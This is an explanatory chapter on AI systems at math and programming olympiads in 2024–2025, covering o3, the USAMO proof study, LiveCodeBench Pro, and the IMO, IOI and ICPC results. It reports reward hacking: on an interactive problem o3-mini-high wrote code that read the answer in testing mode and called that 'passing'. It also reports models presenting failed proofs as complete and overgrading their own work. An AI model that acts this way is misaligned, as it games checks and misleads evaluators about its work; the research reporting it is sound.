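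The engineers split every problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The scaffold sorted them with a more careful version of AlphaCode's clustering. The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others, called validators, that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The scaffold kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, and clustered programs whose outputs matched on all 256. It ranked the clusters with a trained scoring model, marking down programs that failed the examples in the problem statement or the model's own tests. The engineers had tuned the ranking's weights on problems from earlier IOIs.

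The scaffold then submitted the best program from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtask and rotating through the others. It also used programs the judges had accepted to filter candidates for harder subtasks. For example, if one subtask allows only lists of up to ten numbers and a harder one allows up to a hundred thousand, a correct program for the harder subtask must also give the right answers for short lists. The scaffold would therefore discard any program for the harder subtask whose outputs on short lists differed from the accepted program's.

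With its selection strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, at the 49th percentile of the contest. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added 57 points. OpenAI also found that with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model would have scored 362.14, just above the gold cutoff of about 360.

That last number amounts to using the judges' hidden tests to pick the best programs, so it isn't a contest result. But it shows that the weakness was in selection, since the model had written programs good enough for gold and the scaffold couldn't identify them.

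### o3 without the strategy

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it in April 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), o3 used about ten times as much computation in training as o1, and about ten times as much reasoning when answering. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools, for example to run code.

On the same six IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. It received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 solutions to it, instead of 10,000 per subtask. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

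o3 had come to use part of the hand-built strategy on its own. When it couldn't easily confirm that a fast program was right, it often did what a careful contestant does and wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, then compared the two on small inputs. In one example, the slow program lists every possible answer for random strings of a's and b's up to four letters long, and o3 checks that its fast program picks the same ones.

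The two IOI scores are not fully comparable. o1-ioi took part during the contest, while OpenAI ran a version of o3 with newer training data on the problems afterwards. OpenAI says that the contest came after that version's cutoff and that it searched the training set for the problems without finding them. o3 also relied on a human rule, though a very simple one, to select the 50 of its 1,024 solutions that it had spent longest on.

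The Codeforces ratings show the same pattern in smaller steps. OpenAI computed them by simulating top-division contests from December 2023 and 2024.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, dropping programs that fail the printed examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
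| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Human engineering added about 400 points to o1-ioi's score, and o3 scored another 510 points higher without such engineering. This bears on Christiano's argument with his critics over whether a winning system would be a specialist. Unlike AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, o3 was a general model. The training that improved its contest scores also raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, to 22.8 percentage points above o1's.

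At the December preview OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems with checkable answers. Earlier models had solved 2%. Weeks before, the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problems would probably resist AI "for several years at least", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *o3, Oh My* (2024). Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which built the test, had expected 25% at the end of 2025. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of the IMO or the Putnam, so a model could score 25% without solving any research-level problems. But Elliot Glazer, also of Epoch AI, said o3 had solved some problems in every tier.

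### What the company leaders predicted

Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that there was "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (2024). Mowshowitz was less sure, arguing that the three months between the announcements of o1 and o3 were a misleading measure of the pace of progress, because OpenAI had held o1 back for safety testing and announced o3 before testing it. Some of o3's best scores had also come from spending over $1,000 on a single task, and no company could repeat that kind of increase in spending many times.

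On 3 February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to three dozen students at an event hosted by the University of Tokyo (*UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students*, 2025). He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked about a millionth among the world's competitive programmers, a later one had reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. An internal model was now around 50th, he said, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

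The first of those ranks can't be a place on Codeforces, because the site has only around 170,000 active users. The later ones can be converted to ratings. o3's announced rating of 2727 corresponded to 175th place, and the best human rating is about 3800, according to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that tracks results. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2727 should finish ahead of one rated 3800 about once in 480 contests. The gap of 1,073 points is almost the same size as the one between o1 and o3, so Altman was in effect predicting one more jump of that size.

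This was the easiest of Altman's forecasts to score because it gave a rank and a deadline. But he didn't say whether he meant the top rating or a win in a single contest, and a model could win a contest without having the top rating. The 50th place also came from a test that only OpenAI could see.

Altman was vaguer about discovery. In Tokyo he said that reinforcement learning made a model better in certain areas, but "it doesn't get better at everything". He expected the first "signs of life on genuine new scientific knowledge" if OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a much larger base model. At a conference on 2 June he said he would bet on agents helping to discover new knowledge in 2026, "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways", according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). Later that month he wrote in *The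 Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights".

These statements give a date but barely specify how significant a result must be to count. A new lower bound in an obscure area of combinatorics would satisfy the June bet, and so would a cure for a disease. When so many different outcomes could fulfil a forecast, the forecaster deserves little credit if one of them happens.

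Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than Altman. When the company released o3 in April, he said top scientists were already reporting that its new models produced "genuinely useful novel ideas", according to Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*. A useful idea is not yet a discovery, because the scientist still has to find out whether it is true.

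Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the most extreme timetable. On 10 April 2025 he told a summit in Washington that AI would take over the work of "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. He attributed this forecast to a shared belief in the industry. According to a transcript of the talk, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he also said that AI would match mathematicians at the "tippy top" of graduate programmes within the same year. His forecast about programmers was precise but wrong, as most of them still had jobs in April 2026. He gave no test for the one about mathematicians. By December 2025 Schmidt said that many people expected "AI mathematicians in the next year", as The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported, which moved the date to the end of 2026.

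Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it in a year. If "code" means code everywhere, the industry as a whole was still well short of 90% six months later. According to Schmidt, AI was writing 10 to 20% of the code in the leading labs' own research in April. Amodei had also written in an October 2024 essay that AI able to prove unsolved theorems could arrive as early as 2026. The essay discussed at length what would slow discovery down.

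Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In a television interview in April 2025, he estimated that it would take five to ten years to develop a system that could come up with an important conjecture as well as solve it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former contest programmer whose rating o3 had passed, told *Nature* in May that AI models were capable of novel research.

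### Proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

While these forecasts were appearing, independent researchers were getting much worse results. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems over two days and, like the IMO, requires full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to several reasoning models within hours of the problems being published, and added new models as they came out, for a total of eleven. Each model attempted each problem four times.

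The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from 2024 and wrote a marking scheme for each new problem. Two judges then independently marked each solution out of 7. They didn't know which model had written each solution in the first group, but they had some idea for the five models that came later.

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did best in the first group, with an average of 2.0 points out of 42. o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, cost $228 to run and scored 1.2. Some rows in the table do not add up exactly because of rounding.

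| Model | Total out of 42 | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Even the four best models earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Only one of the 168 solutions from the other seven models got full marks.

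Problem 5 shows how models that did so well on the AIME could do so badly here. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

(1/(n+1)) × (C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2ᵏ + 2)/3. With k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 that gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6, and it is a whole number exactly when k is even. So odd values are out, and a few more trials suggest that every even k works. That is the correct answer, and on the AIME it would earn full credit. At the USAMO the proof that all even values work, for every n, is most of the problem, and the models scored almost nothing.

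Petrov and colleagues found that models repeatedly checked a pattern in small cases and then asserted that it always held. The researchers blamed training that rewards a final answer in a box, where a program can read it. On Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, but then concluded that it should give a single number and boxed "2".

The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution, most often faulty logic. On Problem 2, for example, Claude 3.7 proved a claim about one coefficient of a polynomial, then treated it as proved for all of them. Other solutions rested on an unproved assumption or an approach that could never have worked. Most models gave the wrong winner for the game in Problem 3, and many tried the same failed approach in all four attempts. Mistakes in algebra and arithmetic were fairly rare. o3-mini often dismissed an essential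 step as "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges couldn't find, including in all four attempts at Problem 6.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' solutions were nearly always written as if they were complete. The exceptions were two of o3's attempts at Problem 2, which included a statement that it had no rigorous proof. For research use, this is worse than a low score, because an expert has to read every proof to find the few that are right.

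Petrov and colleagues also had models mark the solutions, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, whereas the human judges had given them 0.9. o4-mini marked more strictly, but it still overrated the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. This difference may reflect bias towards OpenAI's models. It may also have arisen because their solutions were the clearest, according to the judges, and a model may be more likely to miss a gap in a clear argument than in a muddled one.

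Poor grading also limits how much test-time compute can help with proofs. o1 reached its best AIME score because a scoring model could select good answers from 1,000 attempts, but the same method won't work for proofs if the scoring model passes nearly all of them.

### Hard programming problems

Programs don't need human markers, so a low score on programming problems would be harder to blame on the judging. In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) challenged the view that language models now outperformed elite programmers. A team that included olympiad medallists collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, and sorted them by Codeforces difficulty. A contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem of difficulty 2000. Problems up to 2000 counted as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. More than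 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones.

The researchers tested 20 models with one attempt per problem and no tools. None solved any of the hard problems. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, for a rating of 2116, in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, solving 70.4% of the easy ones and 25.4% of the medium ones, for a rating of 1992.

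The score of zero that drew attention follows from the model's rating of 2116. By the Elo formula, a contestant with that rating should solve a problem of difficulty 3000 with probability 1/(1 + 10^(884/400)), or about 0.6%. The disagreement was over the rating, because OpenAI had announced 2719 for o4-mini. A contestant at that level should solve about one such problem in six.

Zheng and colleagues attributed part of the difference to repeated attempts. At its medium setting, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, although it still solved nothing in the hard tier. They conjectured that tools explained most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points. With a terminal, a model can compile its program, run the problem's examples and compare a fast method's output with a slow one's, as o3 had done on the IOI problems.

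Human contestants can also do all of this. Zheng and colleagues gave the models no terminal, so they measured what the models could do by reasoning alone, in conditions harsher than a real contest. Some of o4-mini-high's failures were compilation errors, perhaps because it had learned in training to rely on a compiler to catch them. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of how well models reason unaided, but weaker evidence of how a complete system would rank against people.

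The medallists compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it. It also failed the examples printed in the problem statement 45 more times, though a terminal to run its code would have prevented most of these failures.

Models did best on problems they could solve by combining known techniques or working through a long series of routine steps. They did worst on problems that depended on one short observation, where most of them fell below a rating of 1500.

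In Colouring Game, one of the paper's examples of this type, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints them white. Bob does the same, but at least one of his must be blue. Whoever can't move loses. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, the result depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate. A solver can work out a value for each length by brute force, but that is too slow for a row of 500,000 cells. Printing the table of values shows that they repeat every 34 entries from length 100 on, so the program only needs to compute the early values. The finished program is about twenty lines long. A model without a terminal can't print the table, which may be one reason why tools helped so much.

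The oddest failures came on interactive problems, where a program has to find something hidden by sending queries to the judges' program. The rating of o4-mini-high, which was strong elsewhere, dropped to about 1500 on these problems. One problem, from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, required a program to identify a hidden arithmetic expression with up to 500 queries. o3-mini-high wrote a program that first checked whether its input included the answer, as happens in a special testing mode. If so, the program printed the answer; otherwise it guessed. The model's notes described this as an acceptable way of "passing". Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means obtaining the signal that marks success without doing the task.

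### The contamination objection

Sceptics' standard reply to any high score was contamination. Past contest problems are all over the internet, along with solutions, commentary and working code, and a model with web access may even find the solution during the test.

This makes results on old problems hard to interpret. In the same month as LiveCodeBench Pro, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported that the best models reached silver-medal scores on past IOI papers and gold-medal scores on past ICPC World Finals. The models may have remembered some of the problems, but the tests also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the results alone whether memory raised the scores.

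The remedy is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. Petrov and colleagues tested models within hours of the USAMO. Zheng and colleagues collected problems while the contests were still running, before anyone had posted a solution, and gave the models no web access. OpenAI took a weaker precaution with o1 and o3. It used contests held after the training cutoff and searched the training data for matches, but outsiders have to trust its account of this.

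Testing models on new problems exposes scores inflated by memorization, and it also makes high scores more credible. When o4-mini-high solved 83% of LiveCodeBench Pro's easy problems, it couldn't have been repeating memorized solutions, because nobody had published them yet. Once problems are public, however, later models may have trained on them. Of the four best models on the USAMO, Petrov and colleagues count only Gemini 2.5 Pro as older than the public release of the problems, so its second-place score is more secure than the top score, from the May version of DeepSeek-R1.

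OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles meant to test whether a system can pick up new rules, after OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public practice puzzles. The scored puzzles were different, so this wasn't contamination in the usual sense, but the critic Gary Marcus raised the broader objection that a truly general intelligence wouldn't have needed the practice. Olympiad medallists all train on past papers, so they wouldn't meet that standard either. New contest problems can't show whether practice on one kind of problem transfers to another kind.

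LiveCodeBench Pro also reported lower ratings on the most recent contests, where o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 points. Zheng and colleagues suspected that setters had begun choosing problems that models were bad at, to stop people from using models to cheat.

### How long the results held

The broadest conclusions were the first to become outdated. Petrov and colleagues wrote that language models were still far from rigorous reasoning at olympiad level, and suggested that existing training methods might not be enough. Their own table already gave reason to doubt this. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.0 points, while its May update scored 12.6 and made no critical calculation errors. In July, models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard on that year's IMO.

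Models took a little longer to make progress on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro. Codesota lists later ratings of 2439 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts the latter 771 points above the 2025 leader. A contestant rated 2887 should solve about a third of problems at difficulty 3000, so a score of zero on the hard tier would now be surprising.

The diagnoses were more useful than the scores. The models had been trained to produce checkable answers and had not yet been rewarded enough for proofs, a fault in training that developers could correct. Some of the specific weaknesses have lasted longer, or at least researchers have kept studying them. In August 2026, *InteractBench* (2026) introduced a benchmark for problems with hidden information. In October, when far stronger models were writing proofs, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) returned to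 proof grading, the task on which o3-mini had given itself 19.5 points.

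## The gold medals of 2025

A month after LiveCodeBench Pro reported that AI models scored zero on its hard programming problems, an OpenAI system nearly won a world final against some of the best human programmers. By the end of 2025, AI systems had also earned gold-medal scores in the school olympiads in mathematics and programming, and had beaten every university team at the ICPC World Finals.

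### Second place in Tokyo

The first of these contests was AtCoder's heuristic final on 16 July, which OpenAI sponsored. In its single problem, Group Commands and Wall Planning, a program must guide each robot on a grid to its target square, using as few commands as possible overall. The program may first add walls and sort the robots into groups, and one command can then move a whole group in the same direction. A well-placed wall stops some robots while the rest of their group moves on, which saves separate commands. There are too many combinations to search them all, so contestants write programs that find a decent plan and keep improving it.

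Contestants had ten hours. They could resubmit without penalty after waiting five minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). OpenAI's model worked the whole time without human help. It started strongly, briefly lost the lead, regained it and was overtaken near the end, as The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and used to work at OpenAI, won by about 9.5% on points.

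OpenAI didn't say which model it had used. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*, the model was specially adapted for the contest, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later included the result among those achieved by the company's "general reasoning models".

Like OpenAI, the Japanese company Sakana AI entered an agent in this kind of contest. In May it came 21st among more than 1,000 people in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. In December the agent won another, against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computing. Sakana AI compares the problems to planning deliveries or factory schedules. They suit a machine because a program can score each new plan immediately, and even a small improvement counts.

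### Thirty-five points at the IMO

On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, which gave them exactly the gold cutoff. Of 630 contestants, 26 scored higher, including five with full marks, according to Scientific American.

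Both models read the official problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose, in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's entry a year earlier had needed hand-translated problems and extra time.

OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the IMO, while Google DeepMind trained its model on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and included general hints on approaching olympiad questions in its instructions. Google DeepMind's model also explored several lines of reasoning at once and combined them before answering. The general hints seem fair, since contestants spend years learning similar ones.

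The grading also differed. Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs independently and had to agree on each score. The IMO's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's, using the same criteria as for the pupils, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's score and said the graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow. OpenAI's were harder to follow, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, compared them to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

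A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* was suspicious that OpenAI had in effect awarded itself the medal. But OpenAI posted the proofs, so any mathematician could look for a mistake. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the conditions under which the model produced them.

Other groups matched the score. The startup Harmonic announced on 28 July that its system Aristotle had solved the same five problems with proofs in Lean. Two academics reached gold with a publicly available Gemini model by having it check and revise its own work. Public models did far worse when used more simply. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released that month, scored 11.9%, or about five points.

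The 2025 problems also suited AI systems. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI pointed out that over 15% of contestants had solved Problem 3, the highest share for a Problem 3 in ten years. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), he argued that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano had guessed in 2022 that a fairly traditional program could win gold in a lucky year, and by Epoch AI's account 2025 was such a year. Even so, two general language models had each written five complete proofs, which was new. In the spring, the best models had earned almost nothing for proofs on the USAMO beyond its two easiest problems.

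### Problem 6

In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles of any size on a grid of 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns. The tiles must follow the grid lines, must not overlap, and must leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. Contestants had to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

An obvious approach is to leave the diagonal uncovered. In a grid with N rows, the squares above the diagonal form a staircase that needs N − 1 tiles, and so do the squares below it. That makes 2N − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the full grid. In grids with two or three rows, nothing does better. With four rows the diagonal needs six tiles, but this arrangement needs only five (each letter is a tile and each dot an uncovered square):

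```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The full grid works the same way, because 2,025 is 45 × 45. The uncovered squares form a slightly tilted lattice, with room between them for 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 by 45. Another 176 tiles fill the gaps along the edges. The total is 2,112, which is the correct answer and little more than half the number of tiles needed when the uncovered squares lie along the diagonal.

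The proof must also show that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. Every arrangement leaves 2,025 squares uncovered, one in each row and column. Suppose the longest chain of uncovered squares going steadily down to the right has length a, and the longest going steadily up to the right has length b. A theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935 implies that a × b is at least 2,025, so a + b is at least 90. The solver then has to show that two such chains force Matilda to use at least 2,025 + a + b − 3 tiles, which is at least 2,112.

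Neither company explained in detail why its model failed, but the problem gives a wrong answer to anyone who checks a few small cases and assumes the pattern will hold, a habit Petrov and colleagues had found in models that spring. The pattern holds for one, two and three rows but fails at four. A short program could have revealed this by trying every four-row arrangement, but the models couldn't run code. The better arrangement is easier to see in a drawing than to find in text. Proving the lower bound then takes an idea that routine calculation doesn't supply. Google DeepMind's specialised systems had also failed on combinatorics in 2024.

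Problem 6 was hard for people too. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored more than 35, which required at least one point on Problem 6. It was also the hardest problem under the definition Christiano had set in advance, so although his forecast about gold failed, his forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025 did not.

OpenAI's model gave no answer to Problem 6. Alex Wei, who led the work, said the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and he saw this as an early sign that the research was working. The USAMO models, by contrast, had nearly always presented their failures as finished proofs. But one blank answer is not enough to judge how reliably a model recognises its own failures.

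### The quarrel over the announcement

OpenAI published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, accused it of taking attention from the students against the IMO's wishes. He said IMO representatives had met cooperating companies on 16 July and agreed that nobody would announce results before 28 July. Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind had held back because the IMO's board wanted experts to verify the results and the students to receive their acclaim first. The IMO then gave it permission to publish on 21 July.

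Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his team had spoken to one board member, who asked only that they wait until after the ceremony, and that they had done so. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest using Lean. The company declined because it was working in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language.

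These accounts are consistent, because OpenAI couldn't break an agreement it had never joined. But someone involved on the IMO's side told Samin that OpenAI would probably have been welcome if it had asked to join. Staying outside also left OpenAI's score without the official marking that Google DeepMind's had.

### Gold at the IOI

In August OpenAI entered the online track for AI systems at the International Olympiad in Informatics. It used several general-purpose reasoning models together and said it had trained none of them for the event. The models had the same limits as the human contestants, five hours a day and 50 submissions per task. They could use a terminal but not the internet, and their programs were scored on hidden tests. Five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. OpenAI's entry at the previous olympiad had finished in the middle of the field despite an elaborate hand-built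 strategy. This time the only added software chose which programs to submit and sent them to the judges.

### Twelve out of twelve at the ICPC

The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, one more than the winning team from St. Petersburg. The system combined GPT-5, which was already public, with an experimental reasoning model. Both models wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit, according to a post by OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted in Willison (2025). The models could compile and test their code but had no internet access. An official ICPC judge evaluated their submissions alongside the students' (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*).

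GPT-5 solved 11 problems, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the remaining problem on the ninth submission. The system needed 20 submissions to solve 12 problems, while St. Petersburg needed 21 to solve 11. Choosing which program to submit, the weak point of OpenAI's entry at the 2024 IOI, was no longer an obvious problem.

Accounts of the contest differ on which problem took OpenAI's system nine attempts, and some mistake it for Problem C, which no human team solved and only four of 139 tried, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025). In a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings, competitors discussing OpenAI's published results noted that the system solved C before L, which 138 teams solved, and that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with C. The system solved its final problem much later. The Neuron's *How OpenAI Beat Every Human Team at the World's Hardest Coding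 Competition* (2025), a podcast with OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, describes a "dramatic last-minute solve". The best candidate for that problem is G, Lava Moat, which only two human teams solved, after 270 and 298 minutes.

Problem G also decided the human contest. St. Petersburg solved it on the third attempt, two minutes before the end. Without it, the team would have finished with ten problems in 1,140 minutes, and Tokyo would have won with ten in 1,116.

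Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which started ten minutes after the students and solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised their work based on all the attempts. Gemini had solved eight problems after 45 minutes, when St. Petersburg had solved four. Its total time of 677 minutes would have placed it second. If that total was counted from Gemini's later start, adding ten minutes for each problem would raise it to 777 minutes, still far ahead of Tokyo.

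### How Gemini solved Problem C

In Problem C, Bride of Pipe Stream, liquid flows through a network of ducts into reservoirs, and the task is to fill all of them as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

A small example shows the idea Gemini used. Suppose one litre a minute arrives at a junction with two ducts. The first carries everything it receives to reservoir A. The second leaks, so only half of what enters it reaches reservoir B, which is the same size as A. If a share x goes into the first duct, A gets x litres a minute and B gets (1 − x)/2. Both reservoirs fill soonest when the two flows are equal. That happens when x = 1/3, and each reservoir gets a third of a litre a minute.

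Gemini gave each reservoir a priority. If A has priority p and B has 1 − p, the first step is to find the setting with the largest total flow after multiplying each reservoir's flow by its priority. This is easier than the original problem because splitting the liquid never helps, so it should all go into one duct, for a total of p or (1 − p)/2, whichever is larger. The second step is to choose p to make that total as small as possible. This happens at p = 1/3, where both expressions equal 1/3, the same flow as before. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, guarantees that the two answers agree.

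In a large network, a program can find the best flow for given priorities with dynamic programming, which works out the best choice at each junction once and reuses it. The program still has to find the right priorities. The graph of the best total against p is bowl-shaped, so the program can compare the totals at two values of p, discard the part of the range beyond the one with the higher total, and repeat until it closes in on the lowest point. With more reservoirs there are more priorities to set, and Gemini nested one such search inside another.

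Gemini found this within half an hour. Every technique involved was standard, but no team combined them in five hours, perhaps partly because each team had easier problems to finish and only one computer to share. Zheng and colleagues had found models strongest at this kind of combining of known techniques.

### What the scores can be compared with

Terence Tao had raised a general objection in July, after the IMO results. He asked readers to imagine an olympiad with different rules. A team leader might give the six pupils several days for each question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks and computer algebra. The leader might also let the pupils work together on one problem, give them hints, submit only the best of their solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if they all failed. The pupils would still have written every solution, but a team that couldn't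 reliably win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and people, and said he wouldn't comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance.

A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. If a system solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

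1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts is correct is about 97%. A system that can identify the correct attempt will nearly always score full marks, while one that submits an attempt at random will succeed only one time in ten. The same model can therefore score very badly or very well, depending on how many attempts it makes and how well it chooses among them.

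The companies disclosed some of these conditions:

| Entry | Time | Tools | Attempts and selection | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AtCoder heuristic final | 10 hours | Undisclosed | Resubmission after five minutes | AtCoder's tests |
| OpenAI, IMO | 2 × 4.5 hours | None | Undisclosed | Three ex-medallists |
| Google DeepMind, IMO | 2 × 4.5 hours | None | Parallel reasoning, amount undisclosed | IMO coordinators |
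| OpenAI, IOI | 2 × 5 hours | Terminal | Up to 50 submissions per task; a scaffold chose | IOI's tests |
| OpenAI, ICPC | 5 hours | Code sandbox | 20 submissions; a model chose | ICPC judge |
| Google DeepMind, ICPC | 5 hours | Terminal | 17 submissions; agents revised jointly | ICPC judge |

OpenAI's researchers stressed that their model had worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or a special program around it. That rules out several of Tao's changes, including extra days, rewritten questions and textbooks. But neither company said how many attempts its model had made in parallel or what the computing cost. In the table, "submissions" counts only the programs the judges received, and the systems may have written and discarded any number of others first.

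Whether parallel work is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Christiano's terms for his bet allowed a company to split its hardware among many approaches if an automatic rule chose the answer. That is reasonable for a forecast about what AI can do, because a company could use the same hardware on a scientific problem. It is less reasonable for a claim that a model thinks as well as a pupil, who works alone and has four and a half hours. At the ICPC, three students share one computer and must decide which problem to type in next, while an AI system can work on all 12 at once. Gemini's lead on time is therefore weaker evidence of its ability than its solution to Problem C.

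Tao's point about silent withdrawal applies most strongly to OpenAI at the IMO. OpenAI announced its entry only after succeeding, so outsiders couldn't know whether they would have heard about a failure. This was less of a problem at the two programming contests in August and September, because OpenAI took part through the organisers, but supervision was still limited. Lin and Cheng write that the ICPC confirmed Gemini's solutions but didn't validate the system, its processes or the underlying model. Competitors in the Codeforces thread also noticed that the ICPC, in its own announcement, described OpenAI as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". They suspected that OpenAI had more computing power or fewer restrictions than Google DeepMind, which had worked in something closer to a copy of the contest.

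One of them wondered whether a system could use repeated submissions to work out the hidden tests. Another answered that the ICPC tells a team only whether its program was wrong, too slow or accepted, not which test it failed. Eight rejections would therefore have given OpenAI very little to exploit. They would have added 160 minutes to its time, but the ICPC ranks teams first by the number of problems solved, so OpenAI would still have won.

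### How the forecasts did

Prediction markets had rated an IMO gold in 2025 as unlikely. A series of median forecasts that circulated after the result had put the expected date at 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 in July 2024. People in the field were also surprised. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said he had thought gold in 2025 "really unlikely" when Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI. As a doctoral student in 2021, he had predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

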